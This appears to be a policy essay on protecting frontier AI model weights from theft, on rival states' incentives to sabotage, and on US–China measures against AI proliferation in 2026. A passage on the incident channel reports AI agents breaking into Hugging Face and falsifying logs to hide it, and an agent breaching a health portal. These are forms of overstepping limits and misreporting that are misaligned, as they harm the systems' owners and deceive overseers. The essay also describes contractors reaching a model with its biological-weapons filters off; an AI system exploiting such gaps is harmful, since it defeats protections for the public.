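RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each class that would usually stop it. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and AI company staff, and listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to seizing the building with soldiers. Attackers have already used most of these methods somewhere.

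| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights that stay on servers; monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disloyal employees | Few people with access, through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
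| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how badly the attacker wants the model. SL4 should stop the kind of operation that the strongest states can mount more than 100 times a year, while SL5 is meant to stop the handful they care about most. A government that believed a rival's AI would end its independence would presumably count stealing it among those few.

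At SL5, the weights have no connection to the outside world except when the model is serving users. Nobody works near them unsupervised, and even authorised staff cannot carry large amounts of data out of the room. The company makes its own software and hardware or buys them from an extremely reliable source, and it gives its executives personal protection. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. It also called for more research on how to serve customers at that level, since a commercial model has to be online.

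The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everybody out, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Some called this a powerful defence that would barely affect customers, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

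DeepSeek's figures show why both views are plausible. The 168 billion tokens that its service generated in a day are roughly 670 gigabytes of text at four bytes a token. A one-terabyte model is therefore about as large as a day and a half of replies, so a limit on outgoing data high enough to serve customers would hardly slow a thief who controlled all the traffic. A thief who could only disguise the weights as 1 per cent of the traffic would need about five months.

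### Where the laboratories stand

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes its models are highly protected against most attackers trying to steal the weights, but it cannot promise a specific level of protection against future attackers. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security to measure how much productivity was lost, though it had put less work into the physical protection they would need. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

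The company aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also thinks its AI could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the company will have the model most worth stealing some months before most of these improvements are in place.

Anthropic previously promised, in a policy quoted by the blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, that its next security standard would protect weights from state-level adversaries. The post adds that no other company then claimed to want this, and that Anthropic did not seem to be on track. In the third version of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic said it had always expected some later safeguards, such as preventing states from misusing its models, to be difficult or impossible for one company alone. This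 version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the industry-wide recommendations name SL4, which a top-priority state operation could still defeat.

OpenAI has tightened its security because of what its models can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that its newest model, Astra, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists the stricter rules for work on such models, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights. Anyone who stole Astra would gain a tool for stealing other companies' models.

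Outside assessments are less flattering, and they disagree about whether the leading companies can stop skilled criminals. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts these companies at roughly SL3, enough to stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not states. *After Mythos*, from IAPS, where Delaney works, considers most of them vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well. Published policies cannot settle the disagreement. Weight security appears in 11 of the company safety policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that such policies have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

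One incident supports the gloomier assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, apparently in the same April breach that exposed Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic closed the route within 90 minutes of learning about it, but only learned about it from an outside tip. Nobody took any weights, so the incident is better evidence of how well the company notices intruders than of whether they could have copied the model.

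### A claim about spies

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports the claim without any evidence. Coxon knows more about hiring, since he went through it at both companies. He says the laboratories vet staff far less strictly than defence contractors do, and he wants mandatory background checks. He left Anthropic to warn the public about AI, so he has a reason to emphasise the dangers.

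The claim is plausible, because a superpower would be foolish not to try, but a spy employed at an AI company may still be unable to steal the weights. At a company that met SL3, few employees would have access to the weights, and those few would have trouble copying them. The spy could more easily take the model's design, which RAND notes is small enough for an engineer to memorize. Background checks would help only somewhat, because an employee can become a spy after being hired, as Khan seems to have done.

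### Why a saboteur wants its rival to have good locks

Security makes sabotage more useful in three ways. In the worked example, sabotage was worthwhile against one holder but not against five, so each prevented theft helps keep the threat credible. Fewer thefts also mean fewer hidden holders, so the saboteur can be more confident that it has found them all. And a state that does not expect the weights to be stolen can wait until it knows whether a project is dangerous, instead of striking early on poor information.

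A state that relies on sabotage therefore benefits when a company in a rival state stops criminals from stealing its models, although the company pays for the security. The benefit is limited because securing American models would not stop a criminal from downloading an open-weight Chinese one.

### Why a secure lead is more dangerous

Better security can also make states race harder. If a rival can easily steal the winner's model, winning brings only a brief lead and losing is bearable. Suppose a state values being the only leader at *W*, trailing a sole leader at *L* and sharing the lead at *S*, and that the loser steals the winner's model with probability *s*. Winning is then worth (1 − *s*)*W* + *sS* on average, and losing is worth (1 − *s*)*L* + *sS*. The difference, which is what a state races for, is

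(1 − *s*)(*W* − *L*).

If better security cuts the chance of theft from 80 to 20 per cent, the stake is four times as large.

The formula applies while the winner is still unknown. Once somebody is ahead, security can have the opposite effect, because a leader with a safe lead can give up part of it to be more careful. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's slim lead after the theft is an argument against a shutdown, and a secure lead of nine months might have made a shutdown easier. But a company with such a lead might use it to get further ahead, so this benefit depends on whether the leader wants to slow down.

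For now, better protection of model weights would probably have only a modest effect on racing. China seems to keep up through distillation rather than stolen weights, and protecting the weights would not stop distillation. But China would lose the option of stealing a model later, when the gap might be much larger. That option would become more valuable if American companies stopped selling access to their best models, because China could then no longer distil them.

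The same option affects the decision to strike. In the worked example, a stolen copy removed 70 of the 100 in danger that the fearful state faced. If the state expects to steal a copy with probability *s*, the danger it expects to face without a strike is 100 − 70*s*. A strike that succeeds four times in five at a cost of 40 is worthwhile when

0.8 × (100 − 70*s*) > 40,

which is true whenever *s* is below about 0.71. Security that reduced the chance of theft from 80 to 50 per cent would give this state a reason to attack that it did not have before.

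A real government would probably try to steal first and consider a strike only if it failed. Better security makes that failure more likely.

Theft by a third party does not reassure the fearful state in this way. If only the two rivals' incentives to strike mattered, the safest arrangement would therefore be for each to secure its model weights against everyone except the other.

### Strong enough and weak enough

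In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI reach a similar condition for a different reason. They argue that a peace based on threats of sabotage largely requires security strong enough to keep AI from non-state groups, yet weak enough for states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. States must also be able to detect and stop a forbidden project within its *breakout time*, the time its developer would need to secretly advance beyond the permitted level.

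Delaney advises against pursuing SL5, but only for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. He reasons that without SL5, rivals could watch American projects and cyberattacks would remain effective, which would make missile strikes less likely. He advises people who prefer the race to harden data centres in advance. The measures he considers good on either view include research on verification and alignment, but not protecting weights.

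On RAND's scale, the security range Barnett and Scher need runs from SL3 to SL4. A company that meets SL3 keeps out criminals and terrorists, and even SL4 would not reliably stop a state that made the operation a top priority. RAND's experts disagree about whom these measures would stop, and the width of the range depends on which of them are right. If SL3 measures already stop everybody, the range doesn't exist, because any security that keeps out criminals also keeps states from seeing inside. If nothing stops the strongest states, no company can exceed the range, and Delaney's warning about SL5 is unnecessary.

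The bottom of the band is the more urgent problem. The companies are at about SL3 according to one outside assessment and below it according to another, and Anthropic doubts that it can have isolated networks soon. Attackers are also improving. RAND's experts rated what each class of attacker could do in 2024, before criminals could download models that find and exploit software flaws. A gang using one of these models may now be able to carry out attacks that once required an intelligence agency, so a company with unchanged defences could fall below the band without noticing.

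Even a company within the band has to worry about what a successful thief does with the model. Suppose criminals have a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer. The probability that they don't get the weights within three years is 0.94. If two states steal copies at the start and guard them as well as the developer does, the probability falls to 0.83, because criminals can now steal from any of three holders. If each state instead has a 10 per cent chance a year of losing its copy to criminals, it falls to 0.50. These numbers are illustrative, like those in the earlier example.

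A state might guard its copy better than the developer does, since it has no customers and can keep the model on an isolated machine. But the NSA lost its hacking tools even though it had no customers for them, and Pakistan's centrifuge technology went to several buyers after more than ten years of secrecy. The risk is smaller if secrecy only has to last until open-weight models catch up. Over six months, the chance of a leak is about 11 per cent in the worst case above. In that case, though, the band only delays the spread of the model.

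A better arrangement may be possible because watching, sabotaging and copying a project involve very different amounts of data. A spy can smuggle out test results or a training schedule in a tiny file, and a saboteur only needs to get a small program in, but copying the model means moving terabytes out. The hardware limits on outgoing data that RAND proposes for SL4 therefore hinder copying far more than watching or sabotage, whereas the isolated network of SL5 hinders all three. A company that adopted the limits without the isolation could protect its weights even from some states, while rivals could still watch and sabotage its project.

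This would prevent onward leaks but bring back the earlier problem, since a rival that could not steal would have more reason to sabotage. Cyberattacks would at least remain an option, so the rival would not have to choose between missiles and accepting its position. Nobody has tested whether a company could stay secure against theft but open to sabotage for long. It would probably repair whatever weakness let the first saboteur in, and Barnett and Scher themselves wonder whether saboteurs would eventually run out of methods.

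They suggest that states could make projects visible by agreement instead of through poor security. Governments could track the location of chips, ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines, and let each other monitor AI sites, as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed reconnaissance flights. Developers could then protect their weights strongly while their buildings remained exposed. The difficulty is that if an AI able to automate research already exists, a developer with limited compute might break out very quickly. States might then have to delete such systems, but verifying deletion is an unsolved problem.

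### Punishing the thief

Governments can also try to deter theft. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, calls on the United States to commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic penalties, if a state steals model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure. The experts consulted for the agenda ranked this as the most important of all their proposals. The government would write a detailed, largely secret internal policy and publish a shorter, vaguer declaration to influence its adversaries. Most frontier models currently belong to private companies, and no American office is responsible for such a policy, so a foreign government may reasonably expect to face few consequences for stealing a model.

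The agenda acknowledges several difficulties. American agencies usually work out who is behind a major cyberattack but have more trouble proving it in public. Declaring AI models strategic assets may also advertise their value and their weakness. The proposed threats cover sabotage as well as theft. Delaney's advice to people who want America to win the race is severe retaliation against sabotage, whereas supporters of MAIM would want each side's projects to remain vulnerable to it.

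How well the threat of sanctions works depends on the thief's motive. A state that wants a cheaper commercial product can compare the expected profit with the expected sanctions. A state that fears domination will accept heavy sanctions to avoid it, as North Korea did to get the bomb. If the threat did deter such a state, the state would face a rival's secure lead and have to consider a strike, just as it would if the weights were perfectly secured. American officials' public accusations of distillation did not stop the copying, but accusing a company is a much weaker deterrent than announcing a penalty in advance.

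Punishment can still deter a state from sharing a stolen model if that state expects to answer for whatever happens to the model, though it cannot recover copies that have already spread. Deterrence of this kind has two requirements that are hard to meet. First, the United States would have to keep some penalties in reserve, because a thief that had already suffered the worst would lose nothing by sharing the model. The United States was already near that point with North Korea after WannaCry. Second, it would have to know whose copy had leaked. Every stolen copy is identical to the original, so if the model turned up with a criminal group, investigators could not tell from the weights alone whether it came from Beijing, Moscow or the developer's own servers. Developers could mark the copy on each of their machines differently, which would at least help trace a leak to the machine where it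 began.

Declared sanctions would achieve almost nothing against the criminal group. Threats are therefore most useful before the theft. Afterward, they are useful only while a few governments hold the weights. Even then, the country making the threats may lose interest in punishment, as the United States did with Pakistan after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

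## How the United States and China responded to spreading AI capabilities in 2026

Sanctions and public accusations deal with copying after it has happened. During 2026 the American and Chinese governments also opened talks and wrote export rules, and developers in both countries began withholding abilities that would help hackers. Some of these steps were meant to keep dangerous tools from criminals and terrorists, while others mainly protected a national or commercial lead.

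### The dialogue and the incident channel

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), discussions in California in 2023 led to a meeting on AI risk in Switzerland the following year. Four people who attended said that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing tended to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, alarmed officials in both countries.

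After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the presidents formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same. The White House version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange by November, while the Chinese version uses "AI" and promises it in November.

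The White House did not specify who would run the planned AI incident channel with China or which incidents would trigger it, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. The channel was still under development by 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch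 New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

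The published agreement falls short of joint nonproliferation. Neither government promised in it to withhold any technology from anyone, whereas the nuclear powers that signed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty promised not to transfer nuclear weapons. Both governments do fear small groups. Before the summit, Bessent said the talks covered out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

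The channel could still matter for sabotage, because an accident can look like an attack. In July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the target had been a Chinese AI laboratory, Beijing might reasonably have suspected American sabotage. A quick explanation from Washington could prevent retaliation for something no government had ordered, but only if Beijing believed it, and a government that was sabotaging its rival would also have good reason to call its attack an accident.

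### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned or restricted exports. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. Exporters of the listed technologies already have to register with the commerce ministry before exporting. The bans were still only a proposal on 20 November, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin.

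*MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis of the draft in the newsletter ChinaTalk, sorts the AI controls into those that mainly protect commercial secrets and those that mainly protect the state. The table uses the same division for the AI items and adds one item from the biomedical part of the draft.

| Technology | Proposed rule | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI that writes malicious code and disguises it, and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Export ban | State security |
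| AI tools that help find software flaws, above set thresholds | Licence | State security |
| Models trained on China's most sensitive data | Export ban | State security |
| Weights and core technology of the largest or leading models | Licence | Commercial secrets |
| Certain methods of modifying pathogens | Export ban | Security against biological threats |

The first row comes closest to nonproliferation. The ministry said such tools could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors or malicious groups obtained them, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry also called for dialogue with other countries to deal jointly with the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. Xinhua's Chinese text of the ministry's answers uses the word *kuosan* (扩散) for "spread," which Chinese officials also use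 for nuclear proliferation.

The draft would require a licence for a large model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion weights, or ranked among the world's top ten by measures that include performance and usage. ChinaTalk reports that four released Chinese models have more than two trillion weights, but that none is thought to have reached the computation threshold, since the largest took about a fifth as much. A developer could design its next model to stay just under two trillion weights, or hurry to publish a larger one before the rule takes effect.

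The draft exempts whatever is already public, so the published version of the open-source hacking tool used against South Korean banks would presumably escape the ban. The ministry also promised automatic licences for publishing AI technology as open source. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered under the interim rule and completed open releases within a week, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays an account run by the state broadcaster. So far the new system has given Beijing more information about what leaves the country but has not visibly slowed those exports.

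Specialised hacking tools are also easier to restrict than general models. A general model that writes excellent software will probably be good at breaking it, yet it would need at most a licence unless it was built for attack. Selling access to it over the internet would not require a licence, because the weights stay with the developer.

### Holding back models

American developers restrained themselves first. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson wrote in November that Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public and given it to selected organisations for defensive security work. This is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model. It also protects Anthropic's lead, because nobody can distil a model they cannot query.

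In June the American government went further. The Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its strongest models, on national security grounds, and later lifted the restriction, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report. A trade bulletin from Shenzhen's city government, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), records that the department had withdrawn the order by 6 July, so it lasted about five weeks at most. This was unilateral nonproliferation, and it covered friendly countries as well as rivals. Foreign customers lost access to tools they could have used for defence, while anyone could still download a slightly older model from China.

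Chinese developers followed in the autumn. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights in August but first reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that the hacking ability of models, and soon their biological ability, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm".

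Ding and Anderson connect these changes to the government's proposal and other official signals, so the changes were probably not fully voluntary. They also don't prove that the companies shared a motive. Tencent and Moonshot gave up some ability, which is hard to explain by profit alone, whereas Alibaba's decision also makes customers come to Alibaba. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Alibaba had announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion weights, and a company spending that much on training may want to stop giving the results away.

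Removing hacking material from a model's training data is harder to undo than teaching the model to refuse. Refusal training can be reversed with little effort because the model still has the ability. Teaching a model to attack systems when it never learned how takes data and some expertise, though much less than training a model from the beginning. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, called the approach a good balance of cost and effectiveness but said that no method could remove the risk completely. The approach also does nothing about earlier models. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

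These are parallel acts of restraint by companies and governments that do not trust one another. Neither side's limits depend on the other's, so a change of policy in one country would not formally release the other from its own. But no inspector checks whether a company has removed what it claims to have removed.

### Whether sabotage came into it

Neither government said it took these steps because sabotage had become futile. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from the technology's risks and to prevent misunderstandings between them. China's commerce ministry cited misuse, the loss of human control and the need to manage exports as other major economies do. Officials may have privately thought that strikes on AI projects would fail, or they may never have considered strikes. Both possibilities are consistent with these statements.

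The threats in these public exchanges were economic. In July the United States threatened Chinese AI companies with investigations and sanctions over distillation, according to a translated protest from China's Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

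Chip restrictions achieve some of what sabotage would, without force. By the rough rule fitted earlier to the Chinese lag, a measure that cut China's compute by a fifth would set it back by about one more month. That is a small gain, but the restrictions kill no one, and the American government can repeat or withdraw them as it likes. Whether or not sabotage would work, the United States therefore has less need of it than China, which lacks this option.

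The two governments' public silence about sabotage is weak evidence about any secret plans. Historians learned the details of the plans to bomb China's nuclear plants decades later, from declassified files. If either government has studied attacks on the other's AI projects, its reasons for rejecting them are likely to be secret too. The events of 2026 better support a narrower conclusion, that the two rivals began to worry jointly about small groups without first trying sabotage or openly renouncing it.

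### The case for adapting to diffusion

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems people build and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block useful applications along with harmful ones. It proposes complementing these controls with adaptation, which it defines as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion.

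The definition takes the spread as given and covers what happens afterwards. Someone still has to use the model harmfully, the use has to succeed, and the initial damage has to grow into something worse. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that avoid the harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. Against a cyberattack on a power grid, for example, police might arrest the attacker beforehand, but they would need to know who has the model. Without knowing that, engineers might still fix the flaw the attacker needs, and the operator might still keep spare equipment to restore power within hours.

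In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favored resilience over nonproliferation. They argued that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, so nonproliferation would need ever harsher enforcement. They also thought it could make the world more fragile. If governments allowed only a few companies to have strong models, society would depend on those companies, and a single leak or failure would do more damage because everyone else would have less experience defending against such systems.

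Narayanan and Kapoor's argument assumes that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions come quickly. That would give defenders time. But slow change can also weaken defence. A hospital may take years to replace old software, as the NHS found with WannaCry, while a criminal gang can adopt a new tool without waiting for approval. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy but too optimistic about security.

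Later supporters of resilience include the RAND analysts Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller. The Chinese government defends diffusion on different grounds. Replying to the American advisory on distillation in September, its commerce ministry called the technique neutral and said it helped close development gaps and spread the benefits of AI, according to a translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*. A country that gains from copying has an obvious interest in this position, but the point about benefits is fair, since hospitals and universities in poor countries can run free models that nobody can later withdraw.

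### Threats that are easier to build than to stop

Barnett and Scher object that some threats, such as biological weapons, are easier to create than to defend against. Software is relatively easy to defend because a manufacturer can write one fix and copy it to millions of computers for almost nothing. A contagious pathogen copies itself, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and injected into people, many of whom may refuse it.

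A simple calculation shows how much resilience has to achieve when restriction fails. Suppose each group with a dangerous model is equally likely to attempt an attack, and defences stop a fraction *d* of attempts. The expected number of successful attacks is proportional to

*k*(1 − *d*),

where *k* is the number of groups. Ten groups facing no defences produce as many successes as a thousand groups facing defences that stop 99 per cent. For ordinary cybercrime, stopping 90 per cent might be a good result, since society can live with the rest. If one success could start a pandemic, even the ten groups may be too many, and a defence that works 99 times in 100 is not reassuring against a thousand.

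Supporters of resilience can reasonably answer that a model's advice is not enough to make a pathogen, just as Khan's drawings were not enough to make enriched uranium. The attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and governments can add safeguards at that stage, for example by requiring companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen their customers. China's draft export controls take a similar approach to pathogens by banning the export of specified techniques for modifying them, without the exceptions offered for commercial drug platforms, according to National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

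But restricting DNA and laboratory techniques is also nonproliferation, applied to the physical means instead of the weights. The disagreement is partly about where to restrict. Physical goods are much easier to track than files, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor's approach. Barnett and Scher's worry becomes stronger if AI steadily reduces the skill and equipment an attacker needs, because the physical barriers then weaken as the models improve. How quickly that is happening is an empirical question, and it matters more to this argument than anything the two governments have said about open source.

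### How long restriction could hold

Free models trail the best American ones by about six and a half months, and they have lagged by a similar amount in hacking. So without further restrictions, limiting access to a frontier model gives defenders roughly half a year to fix the flaws the model finds.

Extending the delay requires restraint from every developer that is nearly level with the leader. If the six Chinese companies named in the American advisory each had an 80 per cent chance of withholding a dangerous model for a year, and decided independently, the chance that all six would withhold it is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. Sabotage faces the same problem when it must succeed against every holder. A licensing rule improves the odds by replacing six companies' decisions with one government decision, as long as the government enforces the rule and the other developers are in countries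 that do the same. Beijing's promise of automatic licences for open releases suggests that it does not currently intend to use the rule this way.

Suppose that it did, and that the leading companies in both countries stopped publishing weights. Smaller developers would still publish. Under the same rough rule, a developer with a sixty-fourth of American compute would lag the leaders by about 19.5 months if it could not distil their models, and by about 13 months if it could. The rule comes from a comparison of two countries, so applying it to one small company is a large extrapolation. A successful theft could end the delay at any time, and automated research might completely change the relationship between compute and lag. Still, a plausible guess is that strict restriction could hold for a year to a year and a half, compared with half a year now.

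Whether that lag is long enough depends on how long the defence takes to build. If it takes two years, a lag of six and a half months leaves about 17 months in which attackers have the ability but defenders are not ready. A lag of 13 months cuts that to 11, and one of 19.5 months cuts it to less than five. Many software flaws take only weeks to fix, but better ventilation, vaccine factories and screening of DNA orders could easily take more than two years. Restricting the models would therefore help against a biological attack mainly if governments had already begun building those defences.
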